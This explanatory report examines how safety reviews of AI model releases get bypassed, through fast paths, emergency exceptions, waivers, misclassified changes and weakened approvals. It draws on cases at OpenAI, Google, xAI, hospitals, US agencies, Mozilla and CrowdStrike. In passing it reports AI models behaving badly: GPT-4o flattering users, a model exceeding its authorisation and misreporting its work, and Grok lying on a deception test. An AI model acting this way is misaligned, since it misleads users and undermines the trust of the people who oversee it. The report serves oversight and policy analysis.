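# How safety reviews of AI releases are bypassed: fast paths, emergency exceptions and weakened approvals

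## What is a safety gate, and what counts as bypassing one?

A safety gate is a point in an AI model's release pipeline that the model, or a change to it, may not pass until a required check or approval is complete. The release pipeline is the series of steps from development to use. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test a new model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before the public can use it, and someone with authority then decides whether to release it.

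The companies mostly set these rules themselves. Since 2023 they have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it must do when it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covered twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and counted nine with conditions for halting a deployment. Such conditions are harder to follow than to write, because when a launch is late or a competitor ships first, staff under pressure can skip a check, cut it short or decide that the rule never applied.

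### From checkpoint to release

Developers start from a base model trained on a vast body of text. They train it further on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model's responses are scored and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. During this training they save versions of the model, called checkpoints, and pick one as the candidate for release.

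OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail what happens to a candidate next. The company published it on 2 May 2025, just after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since its launch. For each one, staff tested many small training adjustments separately, merged them into one model and evaluated the result. That last evaluation is important because the adjustments can interact. OpenAI's early assessment was that several adjustments, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have tipped the model into sycophancy.

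For some checks on the candidate, a bad result was enough to block a launch. Others were advisory, so the people deciding received the results but could launch anyway. The table lists the checks as of spring 2025. The Model Spec is OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, and red-teamers are people who deliberately attack a model to find its failures.

| Check | What it covered | Role in the launch decision |
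|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Advisory |
| Spot checks by internal experts ("vibe checks") | How the model felt in use, judged against the Model Spec | Advisory |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users; also answers on subjects like suicide and health | Blocking |
| Hallucination and deception evaluations | False statements and misleading behaviour | Mostly for tracking progress |
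| Frontier-risk tests, for potentially frontier models | Help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | Blocking, as part of the safety evaluations |
| Red-teaming, for frontier models and risky new products | Known harms and unknown ones | Part of the safety evaluations |
| Small A/B tests on real users | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Advisory |

Among the advisory checks, a good A/B result counted as a reason to launch, but expert testers' unease did not carry equal weight against launching. So OpenAI released the April 2025 update even though some testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. A gate can stop only the problems it tests for, and none of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that research had become part of the deployment process.

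OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as concerns that could block a launch from then on, even where the evidence was a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement. There is at least one sign that behaviour can now stop a launch. In late September 2026, the company cancelled the release of a new model a day before its developer conference, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users. But this was a prominent model, and the decision followed a series of public incidents with OpenAI's agents. It is harder to know whether the same tests would delay a low-profile update when there had been no recent incidents. OpenAI also still separates the two kinds of check. The contents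 list of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its next release, distinguishes evaluations "used to assess" danger thresholds from "additional informational assessments".

For the most severe risks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for blocking a model. A model reaches High when it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company may not then deploy the model without sufficient safeguards. A model reaches Critical when it opens a new kind of route to such harm, and the safeguards must then be in place during development too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company put a model at Critical for the first time in September 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws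 in well-protected systems.

Even a blocking evaluation does not stop a release on its score alone. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, staff first run quick evaluations with trigger levels they set in advance. A model that reaches a trigger level may have crossed a threshold, so staff then look at further evidence, such as expert red-teaming and slower outside evaluations, and make what OpenAI calls a holistic judgment. People must therefore agree on what a result means before it blocks a release, which leaves more room for argument than the word "blocking" suggests.

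After the checks come a review body, a sign-off and the rollout. Companies often release in stages, to a small share of users or a few regions first, so that problems show up before everyone has the new version. A staged rollout works as a gate only if someone has to approve each next stage and the stages last long enough for problems to surface. OpenAI's rollout of the GPT-4o update was too short for that. It began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. Staff monitored the update for two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong, but every user already had it.

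Companies now also guard stages before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections at each stage. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would put a gate in the middle of training.

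### Which changes need a review

A high-impact change is any change that could materially alter a model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. Many such changes don't involve a new model.

Retrained updates are the most common example, and the GPT-4o episode shows how much one can matter. OpenAI had expected that update to be "fairly subtle" and had not announced it in advance. A change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text, requires no training and takes effect almost at once. OpenAI used one late on the Sunday night to reduce the sycophancy while it prepared the full rollback, and a similar edit could presumably make a model's behaviour worse just as quickly.

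A new tool can change what a model can do without changing the model. OpenAI's definition of Critical biological capability includes a model that, once connected to equipment, can complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat on its own. Connecting the equipment may therefore move the same model across the threshold. Altered safeguards belong on the list for a similar reason. If the company deployed a High-capability model because its filters made the risk acceptable, loosening those filters removes the basis for that decision.

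The frameworks are least consistent about internal deployment, the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires approval for "high-risk internal deployments" when the risk comes from misalignment or automated AI research. For the risk of misuse by outsiders, Google asks for the corresponding approval only before external deployment.

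### Who decides

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an internal group of leaders from several departments. It can recommend deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, and the company's leadership approves or rejects its recommendations. A board committee oversees the decisions and, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. This arrangement may change. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

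Google's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves model releases, while applications built on the models go through separate reviews. Google's framework assigns decisions on severe risk to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. The omission may only reflect how the document was drafted, but outsiders cannot check whether the right people signed off.

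Anthropic has moved furthest from launch-by-launch thresholds. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company publishes Risk Reports that set out whether it believes the benefits of training and deploying its models justify the risks. The 2025 version committed Anthropic to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff could report breaches anonymously, and Anthropic describes its current governance commitments as similar. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

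### Six terms that are easy to confuse

Many launches that had less than a full review break no rule. They are worth distinguishing from launches that do, although people loosely use "bypass" for both.

A fast path is a permitted route with fewer or quicker checks than the standard one. Google says in a footnote that it may skip its full capability assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI may run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model, to find out whether the update needs more safeguards or a revised report.

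An emergency exception is permission to act before the normal review, and complete the review afterward, when waiting would cause harm. For example, a team could use one to fix a model that is giving users dangerous advice, but not to keep up with a rival's launch date.

A waiver is a recorded decision that a particular release need not meet a particular requirement, which leaves some safety question unanswered. In an override, the reviewers have answered the question, and someone with authority decides to proceed despite their finding. Both can be legitimate, but in either case the company should record who made the decision and why.

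In the strict sense, bypassing a safety gate means putting a change into use without a review that the rules required for it, whether or not anyone meant to skip the review. An engineer who had never heard of the rule has still bypassed the gate.

Erosion is the gradual weakening of a gate that still formally exists. For example, the testing period might shrink by a day or two with each launch, or reviewers might begin to approve launches based on summaries instead of results. Waivers can also erode a gate if the company grants one every week.

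### Five ways a gate fails

1. Staff class the change as exempt, so that it never reaches the gate. For later versions of a model, Google requires a fresh assessment only if the version has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and if the company also believes the increase could undermine its earlier case for safety. Somebody has to make both judgements, and can make them wrongly.
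2. The team skips the approval. The rule applied, nobody disputes that it applied, and the change went live without the sign-off.
3. Someone senior overrules the reviewers.
4. The review takes place but the company thins it, with less time, fewer testers, or a version of the model that is not the one it ships.
5. The company rewrites the rule, so that conduct which would have broken the old version complies with the new one. Anthropic's earlier policy, for instance, promised to bring the risk from its own models down to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did, and Anthropic has since dropped that unconditional promise.

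Of these, only skipping an approval is always a bypass. A wrong classification is also a bypass if the rule, read correctly, required a review, but it is much harder to spot because someone has recorded on a form in the file that no review was needed. Overruling a review is an override if the person had the authority to do it. Thinning a review is usually erosion. Rewriting the rule is none of these if the company did it openly and before the launch in question, so a company could report no bypasses and still have much weaker gates than it had two years earlier.

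### Three invented cases

Suppose an on-call engineer finds on a Saturday night that a new version of a chatbot is encouraging users in distress to harm themselves. She restores the previous version within the hour and tells the review body on Monday. If the company's rules allow this, she has properly used an emergency exception. If they don't, she has technically bypassed the safety gate, and the sensible response is to fix the rules. Patching the system prompt instead would be harder to justify, because it creates a combination of model and instructions that nobody has tested, while a rollback restores a version that has already been reviewed. The rules might reasonably allow either on a Saturday night, but the patch needs the Monday review far more, and it becomes a bypass if that review never happens.

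If an executive approves a launch against the safety reviewers' advice, under rules like OpenAI's that let leadership reject a recommendation, this is an override rather than a bypass. The review took place, the reviewers reached a finding, and the executive had the right to set it aside, even if doing so was reckless. The executive has no such right where the rules leave no discretion. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, so an executive who agreed that the risk was too high and launched anyway would break the rule, while one who disagreed that it was too high would not. Such a prohibition is therefore weak if the person it restrains also decides whether the risk is acceptable.

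In the last and hardest case, a team completes every required test on one checkpoint, trains the model for another two weeks, and releases the later version. Testing early is acceptable in itself, since it leaves time to fix what the testers find. According to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside red-teamers access to snapshots of GPT-4o from various stages of training. The classification depends on whether anyone then established that the released model was close enough to the tested one. At Google, after a round of post-training, staff compare the new checkpoint with the last one that had a full assessment, and may rerun lighter tests to confirm that it remains below the danger thresholds. Relying on the older results is a fast path if a comparison of that sort was made. If it wasn't, the release is a bypass when the rules required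 tests on the released version. It is erosion if the rules don't specify which version to test, because the approval on file is for a model that the public never received.

### Why a fast path is not in itself a bypass

No company could give every change a full safety review. Spending weeks red-teaming a corrected typo would not make anyone safer, and it would take red-teamers away from changes that need them. OpenAI cites more frequent deployments as a reason for relying on evaluations that staff can run quickly and repeatedly, with occasional deeper studies to confirm that the quick ones still work.

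The fact that a change took the fast path is little evidence that it bypassed the safety gate. The company followed its own process, good or bad, if the rules specified which changes could take the fast path, this change met those conditions, and staff carried out the checks that the path requires. But if the fast path has no entry conditions and a team may choose it whenever it is in a hurry, every launch complies with the rules and the count of bypasses stays at zero, even though the full review rarely happens.

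## How do fast paths and emergency exceptions work, and do they stay rare?

Any organisation that reviews changes before they take effect also needs a way to act when it can't wait for the review. The useful counts of how often people use these exceptions come from outside AI, from a hospital, US government rule-making and the makers of the Firefox browser. Exceptions were common in all three, but they did not always keep growing. In US rule-making, they surged and later subsided.

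### The parts of a bounded exception

An exception is bounded if someone reading the rules can tell when it applies, what it permits and when it ends. The rules therefore need to set out six things: a trigger, an authorised person, a limited scope, substitute safeguards, an expiry and a review afterwards. Emergency changes in IT operations show how these fit together. In many IT departments, a group that meets on a schedule normally has to approve changes to a live system. Suppose a bank's payment system fails at two in the morning, and fixing it requires changing one database setting.

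The outage triggers the exception, because payments are failing and waiting for Thursday's meeting would prolong the harm. A duty manager whom the bank named in advance approves the change, and she is preferably not the engineer who wants to make it. Her approval covers only that one setting, not other improvements the engineer wants. In place of the full tests, a second engineer reads the command before it runs, and the team saves the old setting so they can restore it. The permission expires after, say, three days, and by then the team must have obtained the ordinary approval or undone the change. Someone who was not involved then reviews what happened, including whether it was an emergency.

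The expiry and the later review are the easiest parts to neglect, because by then payments work again and nobody is waiting. But a temporary fix with no expiry can stay in place for years without normal approval.

Unlike an emergency exception, a fast path is for low-risk changes rather than urgent ones. It has no expiry, because the quicker check is supposed to be good enough for those changes.

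### Break-glass access in hospitals

Break-glass access in hospitals, named after the alarm behind a pane of glass, is an unusually clear example of an emergency exception. Hospital record systems usually grant access by role, so a nurse can open the records of patients on her own ward. But the thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* explains that care is often too unpredictable for strict access rules, and that in a crisis a clinician's need for information comes before privacy. If the system refuses a doctor a record, she can override the refusal and get in at once, and the system logs what she does. HL7's *Electronic Health Record System Functional Model, Release 2.1.1* (2025), a standard for health-record software, describes follow-up reports on emergency access as "critical".

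A doctor who uses an emergency override authorises herself, with almost no check beforehand. The only real control is the chance that someone will later ask her why, which works if there are few enough overrides for someone to review.

In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) analysed the access logs of a Norwegian hospital whose electronic patient record system made extensive use of exceptions. They concluded that staff's uses of the exceptions were "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions".

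That finding could mean that staff were snooping, or that the normal access rules were a poor fit and clinicians had to override them to do their jobs. It is hard to tell which from a log, but snooping would call for stricter policing and poorly fitting rules for wider normal access.

How often this happened is weak evidence of how often it would happen at an AI company, because the logs came from one hospital two decades ago, and staff there open records all day, whereas few people at an AI company can release a model. But reviewing exceptions afterward should still depend on there being few of them. For example, a company might let engineers edit a chatbot's system prompt at any hour without prior approval, subject to review the next morning. Colleagues will probably read the edit closely if this happens once a quarter, but the review is likely to become a formality if forty engineers do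 it every day.

### Government rules without public notice

US federal agencies must generally publish a proposed rule and take public comments before they issue the final one. They may skip these steps for "good cause", when the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The exception also lets an agency drop the usual 30 days between publishing a rule and putting it into effect, according to the Congressional Research Service (2016). The agency has to give its reasons in public, and federal courts can review and reject them. On paper, this makes the exception much more tightly limited than break-glass access.

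Agencies still used the good cause exception often. *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, used a random sample of 1,338 final rules from 2003 to 2010. It estimated that agencies had published no proposal for about 35% of major rules and about 44% of the rest. Major rules are roughly those with an economic effect of $100 million a year or more. Among the rules without a proposal, agencies cited good cause for 77% of the major ones and 61% of the others. They therefore cited good cause to skip the proposal for about 27% of all rules in each group. An earlier GAO report, also titled *Federal Rulemaking* (1998), had already found that agencies often skipped the proposal.

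A quarter is a lot for an exception, but most of those rules had little to do with disasters. Agencies tended to use "unnecessary" for technical corrections, which makes that part of the exception closer to a fast path. They used "impracticable" when a law set a deadline. Congress caused much of the hurry. Of the 123 major rules that GAO examined in detail, 84 involved a statute that allowed or required the agency to skip the proposal, dictated the rule's content or left too little time. If an AI company published only a single total of "expedited reviews", readers would likewise be unable to tell minor corrections from emergencies.

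The review afterwards was often incomplete. Agencies invited comments on 77 of the 123 rules after issuing them, but on 26 of those 77 they neither answered the comments nor issued a follow-up rule. One of the 26 defined a pre-existing condition under the Affordable Care Act, and 4,627 comments on it had received no published response. The missing responses mattered because GAO found that agencies often improved the rules when they did respond.

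GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counted 128 major rules without a prior proposal out of 1,177 over the twelve years to January 2025, or 11%. This share is not comparable with the earlier 35%, because this time GAO counted only two types of rule. From 2013 to 2019, agencies issued between three and ten major rules a year without a prior proposal. They issued 45 in 2020, during the pandemic, and 24 in 2021. From 2023 the number returned to roughly its earlier range. This is good evidence that the use of emergency exceptions can fall again after an emergency ends.

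The individual rules tended to last longer than the surge. Of the 128 rules, 116 were interim final rules, which take effect immediately and are typically meant to be replaced by a final version after the agency reads the comments. Agencies issued no final version for 64 of the 116, or 55%. Some of these probably dealt with short-lived relief programmes and never needed one, but GAO's count doesn't separate them from rules that agencies simply didn't follow up on.

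Most of the pandemic rules also lacked a second safeguard, an estimate of their effects, which is one of the few checks left when there is no time for public comment. Only 33% came with information on their expected costs and benefits, compared with 93% of the interim rules issued before the health emergency. A presidential order allows agencies to do less of this analysis in an emergency, so they were not necessarily breaking any rule.

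In April 2025, a presidential memorandum directed agencies to use the good cause exception, where it applied, to repeal certain regulations without notice and comment. GAO does not yet know how this has affected the numbers.

The comparison with AI is loose. Notice and comment can take months, so agencies have more reason to avoid it than a product team has to avoid a week-long review. But agencies must publish their reasons for skipping it in a public register, which is how GAO could count them. A company publishes its internal exceptions only if it chooses to.

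### Patch uplift at Firefox

Mozilla's release process for Firefox is a closer parallel, because the software moves through stages towards the public. In the mid-2010s, new code started in a development version called Nightly, then spent six weeks in each of two test versions, Aurora and Beta, before reaching ordinary users in Release. A developer who thought a patch could not wait could request an "uplift", which moved the patch directly into a later version, so it missed six weeks of testing for each stage it skipped.

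The uplift had several features of a bounded exception. A reviewer had already approved the code for Nightly, and a release manager independent of that reviewer decided whether to uplift it. The conditions tightened as a patch got closer to the public. Mozilla accepted most modest changes into Aurora. For Beta, developers were supposed to have verified the patch in an earlier version, and Mozilla discouraged uplifts to Release except to fix problems such as major crashes and security holes.

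*Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (Castelluccio, An and Khomh, 2017) examined 33,664 issue reports from September 2014 to August 2016 and found 7,267 uplift requests, more than one for every five issues, although a single issue could generate several. The table gives the paper's main figures for each version. A regression is a new fault that a patch introduces.

| Destination | Uplift requests | Median wait when accepted | Median wait when rejected | Uplifted patches that caused a regression |
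|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 4,368 | 0.9 days | 2.4 days | 8.8% |
| Beta | 2,614 | 0.7 days | 1.0 day | 8.3% |
| Release | 285 | 0.02 days | 3.1 days | 7.9% |

The route was used often, but only 4% of the requests were for Release, where mistakes would have done the most harm. The monthly number of uplifts was also fairly stable over the two years, so routine use did not grow out of control during that period.

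Release managers accepted about 91% of requests for Beta and 81% for Release, based on the study's counts of 2,384 and 231 uplifted issues. Half of the approvals for Release, the strictest destination, came within about half an hour. A quick approval may be right for a small fix to a serious crash. The managers said they took longer over refusals because they wanted to be sure. The high acceptance rates could also mean that developers had learned not to make requests that were likely to be refused.

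Still, there are some signs that the rules were not strictly followed. Mozilla's rules for Aurora, which also applied to Beta, excluded new features, but adding or removing a feature was among the five most common reasons for an uplift to Beta. Some of those were presumably removals, which the rule did not forbid. The managers also misjudged their own habits, which suggests that even conscientious approvers may need someone else to track what they approve. They believed they favoured patches that had spent longer in Nightly, but the patches they accepted for Aurora had spent a median of 0.4 days in Nightly before the request, compared with 3.0 days for those they rejected. When the researchers showed them this, the managers suggested it was because they accepted nearly everything early in the Aurora cycle.

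The regression figures don't show how much risk skipping stages adds. Castelluccio and colleagues compared uplifts that caused faults with uplifts that didn't, not with patches that took the full route, so we can't tell from these numbers whether 8% is high. Leaving a crash unfixed for another six weeks also does harm. Among uplifts, the clearest predictor of a fault was size. In Beta, faulty uplifts had a median of 141 lines and clean ones 32.

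The parallel with AI is weakest here. A release manager can read 32 lines of code, but nobody can read a retrained model that way, and a small adjustment in training may have large effects, as OpenAI learned from its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The size of a change works as a test for Firefox's fast path, but it may not work for an AI company's models.

### CrowdStrike's quicker route

The security company CrowdStrike used a fast path for ordinary work for months without trouble. Then, on 19 July 2024, one update crashed millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024).

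CrowdStrike's Falcon software includes a sensor that runs on customers' computers and watches for attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating it. New versions of the sensor went through automated and manual testing. CrowdStrike's own staff used them first, followed by early adopters and then everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The second way was for "Rapid Response Content", files that tell the sensor which behaviour to look for. These files contain configuration data rather than code, and CrowdStrike wanted to send them out as fast as attackers changed their methods. An automated program, the Content Validator, checked each file before it went to customers, but there was no staged rollout. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* notes that this content had not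 had the same tests and reviews as software updates.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a template that defined 21 input fields when the sensor's code supplied only 20. The template, which was for detecting a certain kind of attack, was introduced in a new version of the sensor in February 2024. Nobody noticed the mismatch because the tests and the first updates to use the template accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it. One of the two updates of 19 July did specify a value there. The sensor tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, read past the end of the list into other memory, and crashed Windows. The Content Validator had passed the file because it was also written to expect 21 inputs.

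CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. The company said it had released the files based on the stress test in March, its trust in the validator and the success of earlier updates. The four earlier updates were very weak evidence, since none of them had exercised the 21st field. Past success on a fast path is reassuring only about changes that resemble the earlier ones.

The underlying mistake came through the slow route, in the February release. That release had passed the full set of tests, which also missed the miscount. The quick route, however, had no way to limit the damage. The sixth finding in CrowdStrike's analysis is that every such update should go out in stages. The company now sends each file to a small test group and then to successively larger ones, pausing after each step to collect data. Had it done this in July, a few machines would probably have crashed instead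 of millions.

There was also no emergency that morning. The update was part of what CrowdStrike called "regular operations" and was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques. It could probably have waited a day while the company tested it on its own computers. The route was meant to be fast, but files did not have to be urgent to use it.

An AI company could also release a new system prompt or an adjusted filter in stages, but this would help less than it helps CrowdStrike, because computer crashes are obvious within minutes. If a chatbot has become a little too agreeable, or slightly more useful to someone planning an attack, there may be no obvious sign of it while only a small test group is using it.

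### Google's Green Lane

Google planned a fast path for AI reviews soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. A January 2023 New York Times article, reprinted by the Khaleej Times, drew on an internal slide presentation to describe the plan. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had declared a "code red", and the company planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year. Under the "Green Lane" initiative, Google pressed the employees who check whether its technology is fair and ethical to approve AI projects faster. It also planned to let development teams carry out some reviews themselves and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept.

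The account of Green Lane is credible but short on detail. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), relying on the Times, wrote that Google had "proposed" it, while the Times reported that Google had already established it. Neither report says how many products used Green Lane or names one that failed a review, so they are evidence of what Google's management wanted, but not of what happened to any particular release.

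Still, the plan combined three changes that should be judged separately. Faster review can be harmless if the reviewers get more staff or better tools. Self-review is a bigger step because it removes the independent person whom Mozilla kept even for its most urgent patches. Accepting more risk lowers the standard a release must meet, no matter how long the review takes.

### OpenAI's rival-release clause

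OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a different kind of exception. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) summarises it as "we may adjust our requirements" if a competitor releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". The clause dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on a rewrite of the framework, but two weeks later, on 1 September 2026, OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 version.

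The full wording in OpenAI's framework permits the company to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area", subject to conditions. Set against the six parts of a bounded exception, it looks like this:

| Part | What the clause provides |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this |
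| Authorised person | Nobody specific; under the general procedure, the Safety Advisory Group recommends and OpenAI's leadership decides |
| Scope | Safeguards in the capability area concerned, such as cybersecurity |
| Substitute safeguards | Protection must stay "more protective than the other AI developer", and the overall risk of severe harm must not meaningfully increase |
| Expiry | None |
| Review afterwards | None, but OpenAI must acknowledge the adjustment publicly and share information to show that it remains more protective |

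The public acknowledgement would help by letting outsiders object. But the lack of an expiry is a weakness, because the clause would not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival later improved its own or withdrew its model.

The clause is not an emergency exception in the usual sense, because OpenAI could not prevent a competitor's launch by acting before a review. OpenAI's reasoning is about marginal risk, the risk that one more release adds. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from an unprotected model elsewhere, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm but still inconvenience legitimate users. This argument has some merit, but a second model may be easier to use or reach many more people. OpenAI also decides whether the added risk is meaningful, and it would gain from the looser rule. Several developers could reason this way in turn, each judging the risk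 it adds to be small.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause as soon as OpenAI published it, and named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, as a critic. OpenAI had anticipated the complaint, and its framework presents the requirement to stay more protective than the rival as a way to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". The requirement sets a minimum, but the least careful developer determines how high that minimum is, and it is easy to be more protective than a company with no safeguards. The clause's protection therefore depends mostly on the condition about overall risk.

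A rival's release can also influence OpenAI's decisions without anyone invoking the clause. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group is to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models and their known safeguards, when it judges whether the safeguards for an ordinary launch are sufficient. The group could find weaker protection sufficient because a competitor had already raised the baseline. That would count as a normal review, so OpenAI would apparently not have to announce an adjustment.

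## How does a change avoid review by being classed as minor or exempt?

Every safety review rule has a trigger, the condition that brings a change under the rule, and somebody has to decide whether a change meets it. If they decide it doesn't, the reviewers never see the change, so they can't stop it or point out that it was misclassified. Whoever classifies changes therefore has at least as much control over the safety gate as the reviewers do.

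The person who classifies a change may well work on the team that wants to release it, and classifications can drift toward "minor" without anyone being dishonest. Suppose the team has to state on a form whether an update is "significant", and answering yes delays the release by three weeks. The team will probably mark most borderline updates as insignificant.

Companies face more pressure to find that a model falls below a safety threshold when crossing it would be expensive. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A model that crossed certain thresholds would have forced the company into a very expensive slowdown. He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. Brittney Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits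 of their own safety commitments*. She writes for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, and her article gives the group's side of its disputes with xAI, OpenAI and Google.

### What current rules count as a reviewable change

The table compares the triggers that apply when a company changes a model. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report when they release a new or "substantially modified" model. Google has replaced version 3.0 of its framework, but that version was in force during the dispute over its Deep Think model.

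| Rule | What triggers a fresh look | What staff compare the change with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A new or updated deployment has a "plausible chance" of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not address | The existing safeguards report |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk | At six-monthly checks, the model as of the last report update |
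| Google's framework, version 3.0, September 2025 | The new version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance | Not stated |
| Google's framework, version 3.1, April 2026 | As in 3.0, but Google must also believe the increase could materially undermine its case for accepting the risk | The last checkpoint that had a full assessment |
| SB 53 | The model is new or "substantially modified" | The phrase names no baseline |

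None of these triggers contains a number. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of five leading companies "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority". Leaving numbers out can be reasonable, because a fixed percentage on a fixed test would soon be out of date and developers could learn to stay just under it, whereas a word like "material" can cover changes nobody foresaw. But such a word can also be read to exclude almost any change, so someone with no stake in the launch should decide whether it applies. OpenAI at least names a body, the Safety Advisory Group, to decide whether its framework covers a model, while Google's framework leaves decisions on severe risk to an unnamed governance function.

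OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release to outsiders. It also covers a significant change in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply after the change. The wording is narrower for incremental updates, where the listed trigger is an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability. This is slightly circular, because the surest way to discover such an increase is to run the tests that it is supposed to trigger. Routine tests of maths and coding would probably reveal a large general improvement, but they might not reveal that a model had become much better at, say, troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses.

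Google's April 2026 revision made the trigger for reassessing a changed model stricter by naming the last fully assessed checkpoint as the baseline. But it also weakened the trigger by adding a second condition, that the change must damage Google's safety case. Version 3.0 had given that damage as the reason for reassessment, not as a separate condition. Google can now accept that a model performs much better and still conclude that it needs no new assessment.

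The company triggers in the table cover greater capability or severe risk, but not worse everyday behaviour. They would probably have missed OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which did not obviously make the model more capable.

A company could instead trigger the review with an event that nobody has to interpret. OpenAI partly adopted this approach in November 2026, when its account of its release stages made a safety review a condition of moving a model to the next stage. Staff can argue about whether an update is significant, but not about whether a model has gone from internal use to public release. However, updating a model that is already public doesn't change the model's stage, so somebody still has to classify the update.

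### GPT-4 Turbo and the spoken exemption

In 2023, before OpenAI had a published framework, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, shared a safety board that was supposed to review significant releases. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, that GPT-4 Turbo did not need the board's approval. GPT-4 Turbo was a cheaper successor to GPT-4 that could handle much longer documents.

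Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Altman had said this view came from the company's legal department. When Murati checked with OpenAI's top lawyer, he told her he had not said it. The story relies on unnamed sources and on material that Altman's opponents inside OpenAI gathered before the board briefly dismissed him in November 2023. It is therefore an allegation about a private exchange, and a misunderstanding could explain the conflicting accounts just as well as a lie.

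The exemption may have been defensible, since GPT-4 had already been reviewed and the new model was related to it, but nobody can test that argument when an exemption exists only in conversation. If the account is right, the classification came under scrutiny only because Murati asked the lawyer. Outsiders also had nothing to check it against, because OpenAI did not publish its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) until 18 December, several weeks after GPT-4 Turbo launched.

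### Grok Code Fast 1 and the coding exemption

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly released a model that exceeded its own numerical limit, even though a number should be harder to avoid than a word like "significant". By Gallagher's account, the framework xAI published in August 2025 ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will assert things that contradict what it otherwise treats as true. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on that test.

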